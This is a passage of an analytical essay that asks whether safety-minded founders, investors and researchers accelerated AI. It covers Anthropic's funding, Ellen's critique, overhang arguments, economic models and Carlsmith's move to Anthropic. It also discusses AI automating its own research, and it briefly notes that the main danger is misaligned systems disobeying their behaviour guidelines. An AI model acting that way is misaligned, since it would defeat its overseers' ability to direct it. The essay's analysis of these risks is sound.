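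Anthropic relied on safety-minded investors far more than OpenAI had. After Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy, invested in Anthropic's first round in 2021. The following year, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX supplied $500 million of a $580 million round, for non-voting shares. That round was about half a percent of the private money invested in AI worldwide in 2022. Amazon later invested $8 billion in Anthropic.

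Anthropic might still have started without these backers, because by 2021 venture capitalists were interested enough in AI that the company could plausibly have raised a few hundred million dollars from them. Tallinn has said that a world in which he had declined to invest does not seem obviously better to him. His general policy has been to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety.

This policy works best if Tallinn's money displaces other investors' money. If a venture capitalist would have bought the same shares, Anthropic gets no extra money, and the profits go to safety work instead of to the venture capitalist's clients. If nobody else would have bought them, Tallinn has paid for more AI development and must hope that the safety work outweighs it. He also accepts that an investment can signal approval, and said this had made him hesitate. Wei Dai declined to invest in Anthropic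 largely for that reason.

Safety-minded investors may raise total spending on AI even when someone else would have bought their shares in Anthropic. A venture capitalist who misses out on Anthropic still has the money, and may put it into a different AI company. Total spending stays the same only if that investor puts all of the money outside AI, perhaps into biotechnology or property.

### Ellen's case against Anthropic's founders

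In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who has worked with the research programme AI Safety Camp, argued that Anthropic's leading researchers had been accelerating AI since before they left OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers demonstrated an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, the last important doubter at Microsoft, and impressed him enough that he let the $1 billion investment go ahead. In January 2020 Amodei and other future founders of Anthropic published their paper on *scaling laws*, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. Ellen thinks this paper and the one on GPT-3 showed competitors exactly what to invest in. He believes the group then made matters worse by starting another company that had to compete.

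Amodei's part in GPT-3 is difficult to explain as displacement. Microsoft was about to give OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 of the best available chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one model, at a time when researchers regarded a few dozen chips as large-scale. henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* cites the journalist Karen Hao's account that many of Amodei's colleagues doubted the idea would work. People who expected the plan to fail were unlikely to pursue it in his place. Ngo's *What just happened?* adds that Amodei justified scaling partly as a way to help alignment research. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving supported it.

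Safety-minded researchers also took the idea to other companies. Soon after Irving moved to DeepMind in 2019, he circulated a memo there on the benefits of scaling language models. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into the approach.

Ellen's strongest evidence is how slowly other companies followed. After GPT-3, Google's research chief, Jeff Dean, urged his division to combine its computing and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Meta asked for more resources and did not get them. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a vague project, and that Chinese investors began paying for very large models only after ChatGPT. If nobody else was ready to spend, the people who did spend either raised total spending on AI or brought it forward by years.

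The same evidence limits how much of the later boom anyone can attribute to Amodei's group. GPT-3 did not persuade most executives to spend much more, and OpenAI released ChatGPT almost two years after the group had left. To hold the group responsible, Ellen has to argue that OpenAI would not have got that far without them. He thinks it might have run out of money or computing power. But he acknowledges that Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling work, that Alec Radford co-led it, and that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, also wanted to scale. None of those four went to Anthropic, so it seems more likely that OpenAI without Amodei's group would have built a smaller or later GPT-3 than none at all.

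Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Christiano estimates his own effect at a few days. These figures are compatible because Ellen is estimating the effect of a whole company rather than a single employee.

Defenders of safety work at AI companies reply that the safety field is tiny compared with the industry. One of them compared the more than $600 billion spent on AI each year with the less than $0.2 billion spent on AI safety, a ratio of over 3,000 to one. He argued that doubling the safety effort would be fairly easy, while even a large sacrifice by safety researchers would barely slow capabilities progress. He concluded that anyone who does any alignment work can assume they are doing good.

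The ratio is a good argument about someone who takes an ordinary job in AI today, but a much weaker one about 2019, when a few people could influence what the whole industry did next. The $600 billion may be partly a result of their choices, in which case it can't show that their effect was small. The comparison also counts money spent on safety, but Ellen objects mainly to people with safety motives who spent money on capabilities, and the ratio places Anthropic's billions on the industry's side.

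### Dividing the credit

It is unclear how much of the growth in AI spending to attribute to each of the people and companies that contributed to it. Christiano complained that Habryka's causes added up to far more than 100%. A comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* corrected the arithmetic behind this complaint, and Habryka accepted the correction.

The correction depends on the difference between an effect and the *variance* it explains. Variance measures how widely a quantity is spread around its average, in squared units. If independent causes simply add together, their variances add up to the total variance, but the sizes of their effects can add up to much more than the typical variation. Suppose AI investment typically varies by $100 billion. A hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion:

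*100 × ($10 billion)² = ($100 billion)²*

Each cause explains only 1% of the variance, although the hundred effects add up to $1 trillion.

This makes Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT easier to defend. In his original calculation, a $10 billion effect was 8–20% of the variation that depends on products. If products account for half of the variance, the same effect is only 0.3–2% of their share, so many other causes could have had equally large effects without breaking Christiano's rule. The calculation shows only that an effect of that size is not absurd, not that ChatGPT had one.

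Causes in AI are also seldom independent. A reply to Christiano gave the example of two co-founders who are both indispensable to a company, so each can claim all of its impact and their claims add up to 200%. The reply suggested that Google's extra spending might similarly have required both OpenAI's early demonstration of RLHF and leaders at Google who were willing to respond.

The opposite problem arises when either of two people could have produced the result alone. Ngo suspects that the team behind ChatGPT justified the launch by expecting that someone else would otherwise do it. He points out that the main candidates were also researchers who said they were motivated by alignment. Suppose three such groups could each build the product, and nobody else could for five years. Each group's work only displaces work the other two would do, so each can correctly say that its own withdrawal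 would change little. Together, though, the groups affect timing, because the product would arrive five years later if all three withdrew.

So adding up individual effects is a poor way to judge a community's overall effect. The sum is too large when co-founders are each indispensable and too small when groups are interchangeable. A person deciding whether to take a job should consider what would change if they alone refused. Funders, and organisations that advise hundreds of people on their careers, should consider what would happen if the whole group acted differently.

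Christiano thought he and Habryka differed here because they disagree more generally about history. He tends to explain the growth of a technology by fundamentals, such as falling computing costs and obvious uses, while Habryka gives more weight to particular decisions and accidents. If fundamentals matter most, safety-minded founders mainly displaced others or moved spending forward a little, but if decisions and accidents matter more, those founders may have created an industry that would otherwise have taken much longer to appear.

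### What would have happened without them

In a 2023 debate on LessWrong, one participant argued that AGI research still depended on people who believed in it. He said DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had pursued AGI when it brought neither profit nor prestige, and that nobody else had a serious plan for reaching it. If all three shut down, he thought the rest of the industry might take a few more decades to get there. An opponent compared this to believing that a technology depends on a single inventor. The world would have had telephones without Alexander Graham Bell, who beat a rival to the patent office. The opponent thought large numbers of cheap chips had made modern AI possible, and that someone would find out what the chips could do as long as companies kept producing them.

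The believer's defence was that AGI resembles the Manhattan Project more than the telephone, because it needed talent, billions of dollars and leaders with an unusual goal, all in one organisation. This reasonably describes AI before 2020 but fits later events less well. DeepSeek and Moonshot reached or approached the frontier, and Meta and Google have spent heavily, without anyone having to persuade them that AGI is dangerous. If the three companies disappeared now, other companies would replace much of their spending. But these competitors had all seen ChatGPT succeed, so their behaviour is little evidence of what they would have done without it.

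*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* describes a fictional world where nobody worries about AGI, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Cloud companies introduce language models as a dull business service, and the public hardly notices them until 2025. Investment starts years later than it did in reality. Meanwhile, chips keep improving, and European regulators force the Dutch company ASML to share the machines needed to make the most advanced ones, so supply is less limited. When companies discover that larger models work much better, they can scale up very fast. By early 2027 they are spending billions of dollars on models, with better hardware and hardly any attention to safety.

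In this version of the timing effect, spending starts later and then grows faster until it has nearly caught up. If that is what would have happened, safety-minded founders increased spending in the 2010s and early 2020s but may have had little effect on the total by the end of the decade. The post says that its story is not evidence. Several of its details could also have been different. For example, without DeepMind and OpenAI, fewer companies might have wanted chips, and manufacturers might have improved them more slowly.

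Cowen suggests another way that worry about AI could raise spending. In Marginal Revolution, he calls the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists in practice, because voters and politicians treat catastrophic threats as a matter for the national security establishment, and more talk of doom therefore gives that establishment more influence over AI. He clearly doubts that it would slow AI down. Governments do find money for weapons that they think rivals might get first, so its involvement could bring new money into AI. However, Cowen offers no evidence that this had happened, and security officials could also restrict AI or keep it secret.

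He also thinks AI progress increases safety funding, because few people take an interest in AI safety until AI is advancing. Money for safety and money for capabilities would then rise together even if neither caused the other. Safety-minded people may therefore appear wherever AI spending is growing without having caused the growth.

### More spending and more computing

Even if safety-minded researchers raise total spending on AI, progress may not speed up in proportion, because part of the extra money goes to higher prices for scarce chips, electricity and staff.

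The standard tool for this is *elasticity*. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers increase output when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. Suppose a new AI company, or new enthusiasm among investors, raises the demand for chips by 10% at current prices. For small changes,

*rise in price = rise in demand / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)*

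*rise in quantity = supply elasticity × rise in price*

With a supply elasticity of 0.5 and a demand elasticity of 1, the price rises by 10% / 1.5, or 6.7%. The number of chips rises by 3.3%, so spending, which is price times quantity, rises by about 10%. The other rows below show how much these results depend on the assumptions. The assumptions are illustrative and were not measured from the chip market.

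| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Price | Chips sold | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +10% | no change | +10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | +6.7% | +3.3% | +10% |
| 2 | 1 | +3.3% | +6.7% | +10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +10% | +5% | +15% |

Spending rises by 10% in each of the first three rows, but the increase in computing ranges from 0% to 6.7%. A critic could therefore show that a safety-minded founder increased spending without showing how much computing the founder added.

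The example also shows where a new company's chips come from. In the main case, the newcomer gets about ten chips for every 100 that the industry used to sell. Manufacturers make 3.3 of these on top of their old output, and the other 6.7 would have gone to other buyers. Whether this is reassuring depends on who those buyers are. If a rival frontier company loses the chips, the newcomer has partly displaced a competitor, but if universities or gamers lose them, most of the newcomer's computing is an addition to frontier AI.

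Supply was tight in 2026, as the shortages at Microsoft and Moonshot showed. Power is another limit, since a company can't use the chips it has bought until it has a data centre with enough electricity. Under these conditions the short-run supply elasticity is low, so much of any extra money goes to the owners of chips, sites and power contracts.

High prices during a shortage, however, encourage manufacturers to build factories, so an increase in demand produces more chips after a few years than it does at first. Expansion can be slow. In late 2023 the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, was reportedly reluctant to expand unless customers took on the risk, in case AI proved to be a fad. An investor who brings money into AI during a shortage may therefore add little computing that year but a good deal more later.

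Some safety-minded people have invested in removing the shortage itself. Ngo reports in *What just happened?* that the investment firm Situational Awareness recently put $400 million into removing a bottleneck in chip production, which he gives as an example of AI safety people seeking out the investments that accelerate AI most. In the main case above, if such investments increase the supply of chips by 10% at any given price, the price falls by 6.7%, the number sold rises by 6.7%, and total spending on chips does not change. That adds twice as much computing as a 10% rise in demand would. Total spending is therefore a poor measure of acceleration when the money goes into supply.

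### Pay for scarce researchers

Experienced AI researchers are even harder to produce than chips. OpenAI spent heavily to keep its researchers when it was still a nonprofit, and Meta has more recently offered enormous pay packages to people who helped build leading models. Training new experts takes years, so higher pay does little at first to increase their number. If the supply elasticity is 0.1 and the demand elasticity is 1, a 10% rise in demand for researchers raises their pay by about 9% and their number by less than 1%. Most of the extra money makes existing researchers richer or moves them between companies.

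Scarcity has the opposite implication for a researcher who decides to enter the field. How far someone else would have done the same work depends on the same elasticities:

*share of a new researcher's work that is a net addition = demand elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)*

When experts are scarce and the supply elasticity is 0.1, a newcomer adds 0.91 of a researcher to the field and displaces 0.09. For a job that many people could do and would take, the supply elasticity might be 4, and a newcomer adds only 0.2 of a worker. So the replaceability defence is much stronger for an engineer who maintains an ordinary website than for one of the few people who know how to train a frontier model. Companies pay those few highly because they are hard to replace.

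An additional researcher with scarce skills does not necessarily raise total spending on AI. If the elasticity of demand for researchers is 1, adding researchers slightly lowers the pay of each, so the industry's total wage bill stays the same while the amount of research goes up. Spending rises if the researcher makes AI a better investment, for example by founding a company that attracts new backers or by showing that larger models are worth paying for, both of which Amodei did.

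## Whether faster progress now means slower progress later

People who defend capabilities work often admit that it leaves less time before dangerous AI arrives, but argue that slower progress later makes up for some of the loss. Progress that uses up an overhang today can't happen again later, so AI may reach moderate levels of ability much sooner and dangerous levels only a little sooner. Safety researchers would then have less time with weak systems and more time with strong ones, and many of them consider time with strong systems more useful.

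### Four kinds of overhang

An overhang can consist of unused hardware, unspent money, unexploited methods or public unawareness.

If manufacturers keep making chips while AI research stalls, and somebody then finds a much better training method, developers can immediately run it on existing chips. AI may then improve in weeks as much as it otherwise would have in years. If developers had already been using all those chips for AI, they would have to wait for new ones before going much further.

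Unspent money can also allow faster progress later. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that he would much prefer a world where the training run that produces transformative AI costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion. His reason was that at the higher price, spending has already risen a long way and has less room to rise suddenly. If the richest developer could raise $100 billion, it could spend a hundred times as much on its next run after a $1 billion run, but only ten times as much after a $10 billion run.

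Unexploited methods are techniques that people already know, or could easily find, but have not applied to the best models. Chain-of-thought prompting was one when only a few AI Dungeon players knew about it. Once developers have used the easy improvements, they have to look for harder ones, so progress slows.

Public unawareness is a gap between what AI can do and what people think it can do. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact to such a gap. He argued that if the gap had lasted longer, progress would have been slower for a while and then more abrupt, because people would have discovered their mistake when the models were stronger. Awareness also affects the other kinds of overhang, since investors who underestimate AI hold back money that could buy chips.

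Efforts to slow AI can create an overhang. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives the example of a moratorium on large training runs, during which the computing power available for training would build up. The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 would have the same drawback on a smaller scale if data centre construction continued. According to the post, new computing technology or a sudden increase in capital could also create an overhang later, which is one of its reasons for preferring an early start.

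### How much time comes back

In a 2023 exchange with Conjecture, Christiano called it "a really strong bet" that faster AI progress now tends to mean slower progress later. He thought it very plausible that making AI look a year better now would bring the end date forward by only half a year, because slower progress later would make up the other half. Progress also depends on investors gradually committing more money, engineers improving chips, people training for the field and companies building products. Impressive AI speeds these up, but by less than a year, because they take time of their own.

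Let *c* be the share of the lost time that comes back, and *v* the value of a later year compared with a present one. The exchange breaks even when

*c × v = 1, so v = 1/c*

With Christiano's *c* of 0.5, half the time lost now is regained later, so a later year has to be worth two present years (*v* = 2) for the speedup to break even. If only a quarter is regained (*c* = 0.25), a later year has to be worth four. If a later year is worth three present years, then for each year lost now the world gains the equivalent of half a present year when *c* is 0.5 and loses a quarter of one when *c* is 0.25. If no time is regained, no value of *v* is high enough. *c* can also be negative, when early progress makes later progress faster.

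Christiano thought *v* was high. He expected investment in safety to grow as the danger became more immediate. He also guessed that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to catastrophe, though he thought the average difference was smaller. Nobody has measured either number. The formula also leaves out any harm from a more intense race.

Even with these assumptions, Christiano considered accelerating AI in 2023 a net harm, though a smaller one than people who ignored the overhang would estimate. He believed that acceleration had probably changed from beneficial to harmful around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He thought that if developers had built GPT-3 in 2010, AI might have reached its 2023 level by 2018. Further scaling would then have been slower, giving the world more time to respond, because developers would already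 have been making larger training runs and using the easy improvements.

Conjecture replied that it agreed about the turning point, except that it would choose GPT-2 or whatever else established large language models as the dominant approach. So both sides opposed further acceleration at the time. Christiano was less certain, and thought it fairly likely that he would later come to see the acceleration of 2023 as beneficial, if good safety work turned out to have begun only when researchers had systems that could show them the dangers. But he thought the acceleration could be significantly harmful if catastrophically risky AI was very close.

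There is good reason to expect a turning point somewhere. As dangerous AI gets closer, an early gain has less time to fade, which lowers *c*. The present also becomes part of the valuable late period, which lowers *v*.

The effect of investing earlier depends on when the danger arrives. Suppose spending on training starts at $1 billion a year and doubles annually until it reaches a ceiling of $64 billion after six years. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms triple what each dollar buys every year, regardless of spending. If a persuasive founder moves all the spending forward by one year, developers have twice as much money as they otherwise would until they reach the ceiling, which puts AI between four and five months ahead. The lead disappears by year six, when spending would have reached the ceiling anyway.

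If AI becomes dangerous in year five of this example, the founder has brought the danger forward by more than four months, and no later slowdown makes up for that time. If AI becomes dangerous in year seven, the date does not change. So the argument holds only if spending reaches a limit before AI becomes dangerous, and only if spending more does not move that limit.

### Objections to using up an overhang

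Conjecture objected that there is no clear difference between removing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. A technique that gets more out of existing models also makes AI more powerful, and later developers can build it into their models from the start. Conjecture added that nobody can tell in advance which combination of model and technique will be dangerous. A technique that is safe with GPT-3 may not be safe with GPT-4, so every advance made without a solution to alignment carries a new risk.

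The alignment researcher at DeepMind who criticised Conjecture's graph replied that Christiano had never denied this, and had claimed that discovering capabilities has one good effect, a smaller overhang, alongside its bad ones. That reply is correct, but it means that calling a project "overhang reduction" does nothing to justify it, because the project's defender still has to estimate how much of the lost time is regained later. Conjecture's point about dangerous combinations can also support either side. If developers were certain to adopt chain-of-thought prompting eventually, it was safer for them to learn about it with a weak model than with a strong one.

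Another commenter said that closing an overhang would clearly be good when someone else is almost certain to close it anyway, and closing it early would not attract more money, produce further insights or remove the last obstacle to AGI. The commenter imagined a button that makes half of the remaining research happen instantly, then stops all progress until the original schedule catches up. Pressing it would give safety researchers years with much better systems without losing any time. Real projects rarely resemble the button, because other researchers keep working and investors notice the results. The commenter later softened the position, saying only that the time lost by closing an overhang usually outweighs the benefit.

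Byrnes doubts that anyone can guess the order in which the obstacles to AGI will be overcome. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, he illustrates this with a writer who thought that a better understanding of the brain would be bad because it would shorten the final stage before AGI. Byrnes asks why the writer couldn't instead welcome that understanding now as a way to make the final stage start sooner. The effect depends on whether people learn about the brain before or after they overcome the other obstacles.

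Byrnes believed there was already a "massive compute overhang". He expected that once anyone knew how to build AGI, existing chips would be enough for a fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If he is right, an earlier start would not prevent a sudden jump. He acknowledges that his view is controversial, and it fits best if AGI requires a new idea that uses computing far more efficiently than today's models do. If developers instead reach AGI by enlarging present models, the supply of chips matters much more.

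### OpenAI's case for starting early

OpenAI used the overhang argument to defend its strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman published in February 2023. He compared four combinations of early or late AGI with fast or slow takeoff, and wrote that many people at the company thought early AGI with a slow takeoff was the safest. Early AGI seemed to make coordination easier and leave less of a compute overhang, and a slow takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem through experiments.

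Within a year Altman was trying to expand the supply of chips. According to GZERO Media's *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions*, the venture was code-named Tigris and was meant to add a major manufacturer to an industry prone to shortages. Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, quoted him telling sceptics that they could work to secure "our collective future" or write newsletters about why it would fail. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, pointed out that by Altman's own reasoning, more computing power makes the transition to AGI more dangerous.

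Altman could answer that chips in constant use are not an overhang, but a company can move them from serving customers to research within days. When someone finds a much better algorithm, a world with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of the resulting model, even if none of the chips had been idle. This weakens the case that an early start is safe, which depends on computing still being scarce during takeoff.

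OpenAI has continued to work on supply. Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026) describes Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip, as part of Altman's long-term strategy. Jalapeño is an inference chip, so it runs finished models rather than training them. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reports that the chip produced more output per kilowatt on a public benchmark than the commercial systems in the comparison. She describes a cycle in which better hardware and models lead to better products, and the added demand and use help OpenAI improve the whole system again.

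Such a cycle makes *c* smaller. Christiano's estimate assumes that impressive AI speeds up the supply of chips and money by less than it speeds up AI itself. A successful product uses up some of today's chips, but if it leads manufacturers to build extra factories, it also increases the number available in the dangerous period. This objection applies most to people who build chips or raise money. A researcher who finds a simple training trick a few months early probably has little effect on factories. Christiano made a similar distinction when he wrote that not having thought of RLHF or chain-of-thought prompting was a particularly bad reason for progress to be slow, since people could fix it so quickly later.

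### How close spending is to a limit

By 2026 developers had used up much of the unspent money that Christiano worried about in 2023. If capital expenditure by the four large companies kept growing at its recent rate of 84% a year, it would reach about $4.5 trillion in 2029, or roughly 15% of current annual US GDP. This growth therefore has to slow within a few years, unless AI makes the economy much larger.

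Cunningham and colleagues mention the possibility that "we run out of GDP" as one of the best arguments against a lasting acceleration. AI has not yet enlarged the economy enough to remove this limit. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

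AI companies reach financial limits before whole economies do. Their revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but most of the money they spend on research comes from outside investors. Spending can therefore rise far above what current revenue would support, but it could also fall quickly if investors became more alarmed than they were in October 2026.

Power and construction are also obstacles. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled in the past three years, but that is less than an eighth of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles every seven months. Late deliveries and shortages have slowed particular companies,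 but the industry is growing too fast to have reached a limit.

Spending will therefore probably reach a limit, but it is much less clear that it will do so in time to help. If AI systems take over AI research within months, the early end of Christiano's forecast, AI could become dangerous while spending is still rising, as in year five of the example. A financial crash or a severe power shortage could make spending reach its limit sooner, but the money that safety-minded people attracted in 2023 would still have had its full accelerating effect until then.

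### AI systems that do AI research

The later slowdown could also disappear because AI systems take over the research. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and those models help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a *self-sustaining acceleration* if AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in computing or the number of human researchers. In their model, this requires

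*return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1*

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so it equals 1. They measure AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimate the effect of algorithms at 6.5, which means that a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points. The effect of AI on research, *e*, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point. The condition becomes

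*1 × e × 6.5 > 1, so e > 0.15*

Their 15% threshold comes from this. Their rough estimate of 9% uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Research productivity would have had to rise more than tenfold over the same period to meet the threshold.

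Whether an early lead lasts depends on how much improving algorithms speeds up further improvements. Let *E* be the percentage by which new improvements arrive faster when existing algorithms become 1% better, including any help from more capable AI. If *E* is below 1, a field that gets ahead then grows at a lower percentage rate than it otherwise would have, because the easier ideas are gone, and it gradually loses its lead. If *E* is 1, the lead stays the same, as in the earlier calculation of exponential growth. If *E* is above 1, the lead grows.

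When algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and researchers and computing follow the same path with or without the early gain, the share of a small lead that has come back after *t* years is

*c = 1 − 3^(−(1 − E) × t)*

| *E* | *c* with six months left | Break-even *v* | *c* with two years left | Break-even *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 9.6 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
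| 0.9 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 0 | none | 0 | none |
| 1.1 | −0.06 | none | −0.25 | none |

Christiano's figure of one half would fit an *E* of about 0.7 with two years left. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies that *E* is below 1, which supports his claim that some of the lost time is regained later, but it does not establish how far below 1 *E* is. The argument for acceleration also weakens well before AI progress becomes self-sustaining. With two years left, later time must be worth 1.5 times as much as present time to justify acceleration if *E* is 0.5, and 5 times as much if *E* is 0.9.

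The calibration depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year. Using that figure doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below their own estimate of 9%. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In a separate survey by the research group METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would be only 2–4% per point. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

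Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate *e*, which is to multiply the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI researchers by a measure of how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Existing studies put that measure between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers if the measure is 0.3, and the whole budget if it is 0.15.

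No company publishes that share, but it is clearly rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart described by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that researchers had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. At $600 per working day, a researcher would use about $150,000 of AI a year.

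Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The company also said that, by its own metrics, it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. These figures measure how much researchers use AI, not how much faster they make discoveries. An agent may spend a day on work that nobody keeps, and a company may spend more simply because the newest model costs more. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code is not always better.

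Evidence about the quality of AI's research is mixed. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Company reports also show that models beat people who spent 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging. These results come from the companies that sell the models, and a benchmark may leave out the harder parts of research. But they all suggest a higher *E*.

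The slowdown could still happen even if AI does most of the work. AI may help mainly with parts of the system that have little room to improve. If the programs that run calculations on a chip already use half of its capacity, even perfect ones can only double its speed. Progress would then speed up briefly and slow again, because the parts that AI can't improve would hold back the rest. AI might also become much better at optimising algorithms without improving as quickly at messier tasks, in which case a rapid acceleration on research benchmarks might have less effect on what AI can do in the world.

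Computing power may be the most important of these limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements in algorithms worked much better at large scale than at small scale. If future improvements are similar, automated researchers could find excellent algorithms and still have to wait for enough chips to use them. That wait would make up for some of the time lost to faster progress earlier, as Christiano expected, provided that chip supply had not sped up as well. Cunningham and colleagues also note that developers may have found such algorithms because they were already scaling up, and might look for different ones if computing power became scarce.

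AI could also ease the limit on chips by bringing in revenue that pays for more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled this effect together with the feedback from automating AI research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research combined with 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning growth without limit in the model, within six years. They found that bottlenecks did not change this result if tasks were automated fast enough. The simulation starts from fully automated software research, which nobody has achieved. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher that can set its own questions and run experiments with less human supervision by March 2028.

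## Whether influence inside AI companies outweighs the acceleration

Nobody can count on slower progress later to make up for the time lost now, so safety-minded people who join AI companies need another benefit to outweigh the acceleration. Many of them cite influence. A careful company at the frontier can set safety standards that rivals copy, publish evidence that its own models are dangerous, and support regulation. Careful employees can steer the company towards these actions.

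That influence has to outweigh several drawbacks. A strong company puts more pressure on its competitors and helps bring dangerous AI closer. It hires people who could have worked for governments, universities or independent safety groups. When respected safety researchers join, it also gains a reputation for responsibility that it may not deserve.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose move to Anthropic had troubled Wei Dai, weighed these costs in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* in November 2025. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying catastrophic risks from AI, and was leaving to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He granted that most of the danger from misaligned AI comes from systems that would disobey such a document. But he thought a very capable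 system might also do great harm by following bad instructions, and that the document could affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

Carlsmith believes that Anthropic does more good than harm on average. He lists things that a frontier company is unusually well placed to do, including alignment research on the strongest models, public demonstrations of frightening AI behaviour, advocacy for regulation and pauses, and a timely switch to automated alignment research. He thinks these outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race and to the earlier arrival of advanced AI. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

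He gives no numbers, and he acknowledges weaknesses in this comparison. If Anthropic did not exist, its safety researchers would be working somewhere else, perhaps at a rival or a government institute. He is also wary of counting on any good action that would cost Anthropic a lot of money. This caution affects the most important items on his list, because halting development at a decisive moment could cripple a company, while publishing alignment research costs it little.

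Carlsmith also denies that Anthropic's overall effect settles whether he should work there. A new employee normally strengthens whatever a company is already doing, so a job at a harmful company does harm by default. But the employee's own work may push the company in a good direction strongly enough to outweigh this. Suppose a company's harm is proportional to the amount of work its staff do. A group of employees then does good overall only if

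*reduction in the company's harm > group's share of the work × portion that nobody else would have done*

An irreplaceable employee in a staff of a thousand has to reduce the harm by more than 0.1% to outweigh the acceleration they cause. If safety-minded people do half of the work and the company could not replace any of them, together they have to reduce it by more than half. The influence argument is therefore much easier to make for one careful person in a large company than for a company that depends on such people.

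This matters for Anthropic because so many safety researchers work there. Ngo cites Habryka's claim that the company now employs most of the AI safety talent in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Ngo had not checked the claim but did not think it was far off. He finds it very plausible that the rest of the movement will end up mainly supplying recruits to Anthropic, which he mostly regards as bad. Carlsmith accepts that this concentration of talent is a real drawback and that he is adding to it.

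He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic, his employer, could play an important role in causing that. In his view no company, Anthropic included, has an adequate plan for building *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. The most promising plan he knows is to hope that alignment turns out easy, or else to get weaker AI systems to solve it under intense commercial pressure. He thinks the only viable justification for building superintelligence is that somebody else would build it anyway, and he would support a global effort to make everyone wait.

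One reader replied that the post gave a full justification for not working at Anthropic and then reached the opposite conclusion. But someone can consistently believe that nobody should be building superintelligence and that a particular employee makes it less dangerous. These beliefs would conflict only if the employee had no real influence.

Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. A commenter asked whether investors would replace Amodei if he tried to do this. Another believed that, as of November 2024, a trust meant to protect Anthropic's mission controlled three of the five board seats, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public.

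### What influence costs in capabilities work

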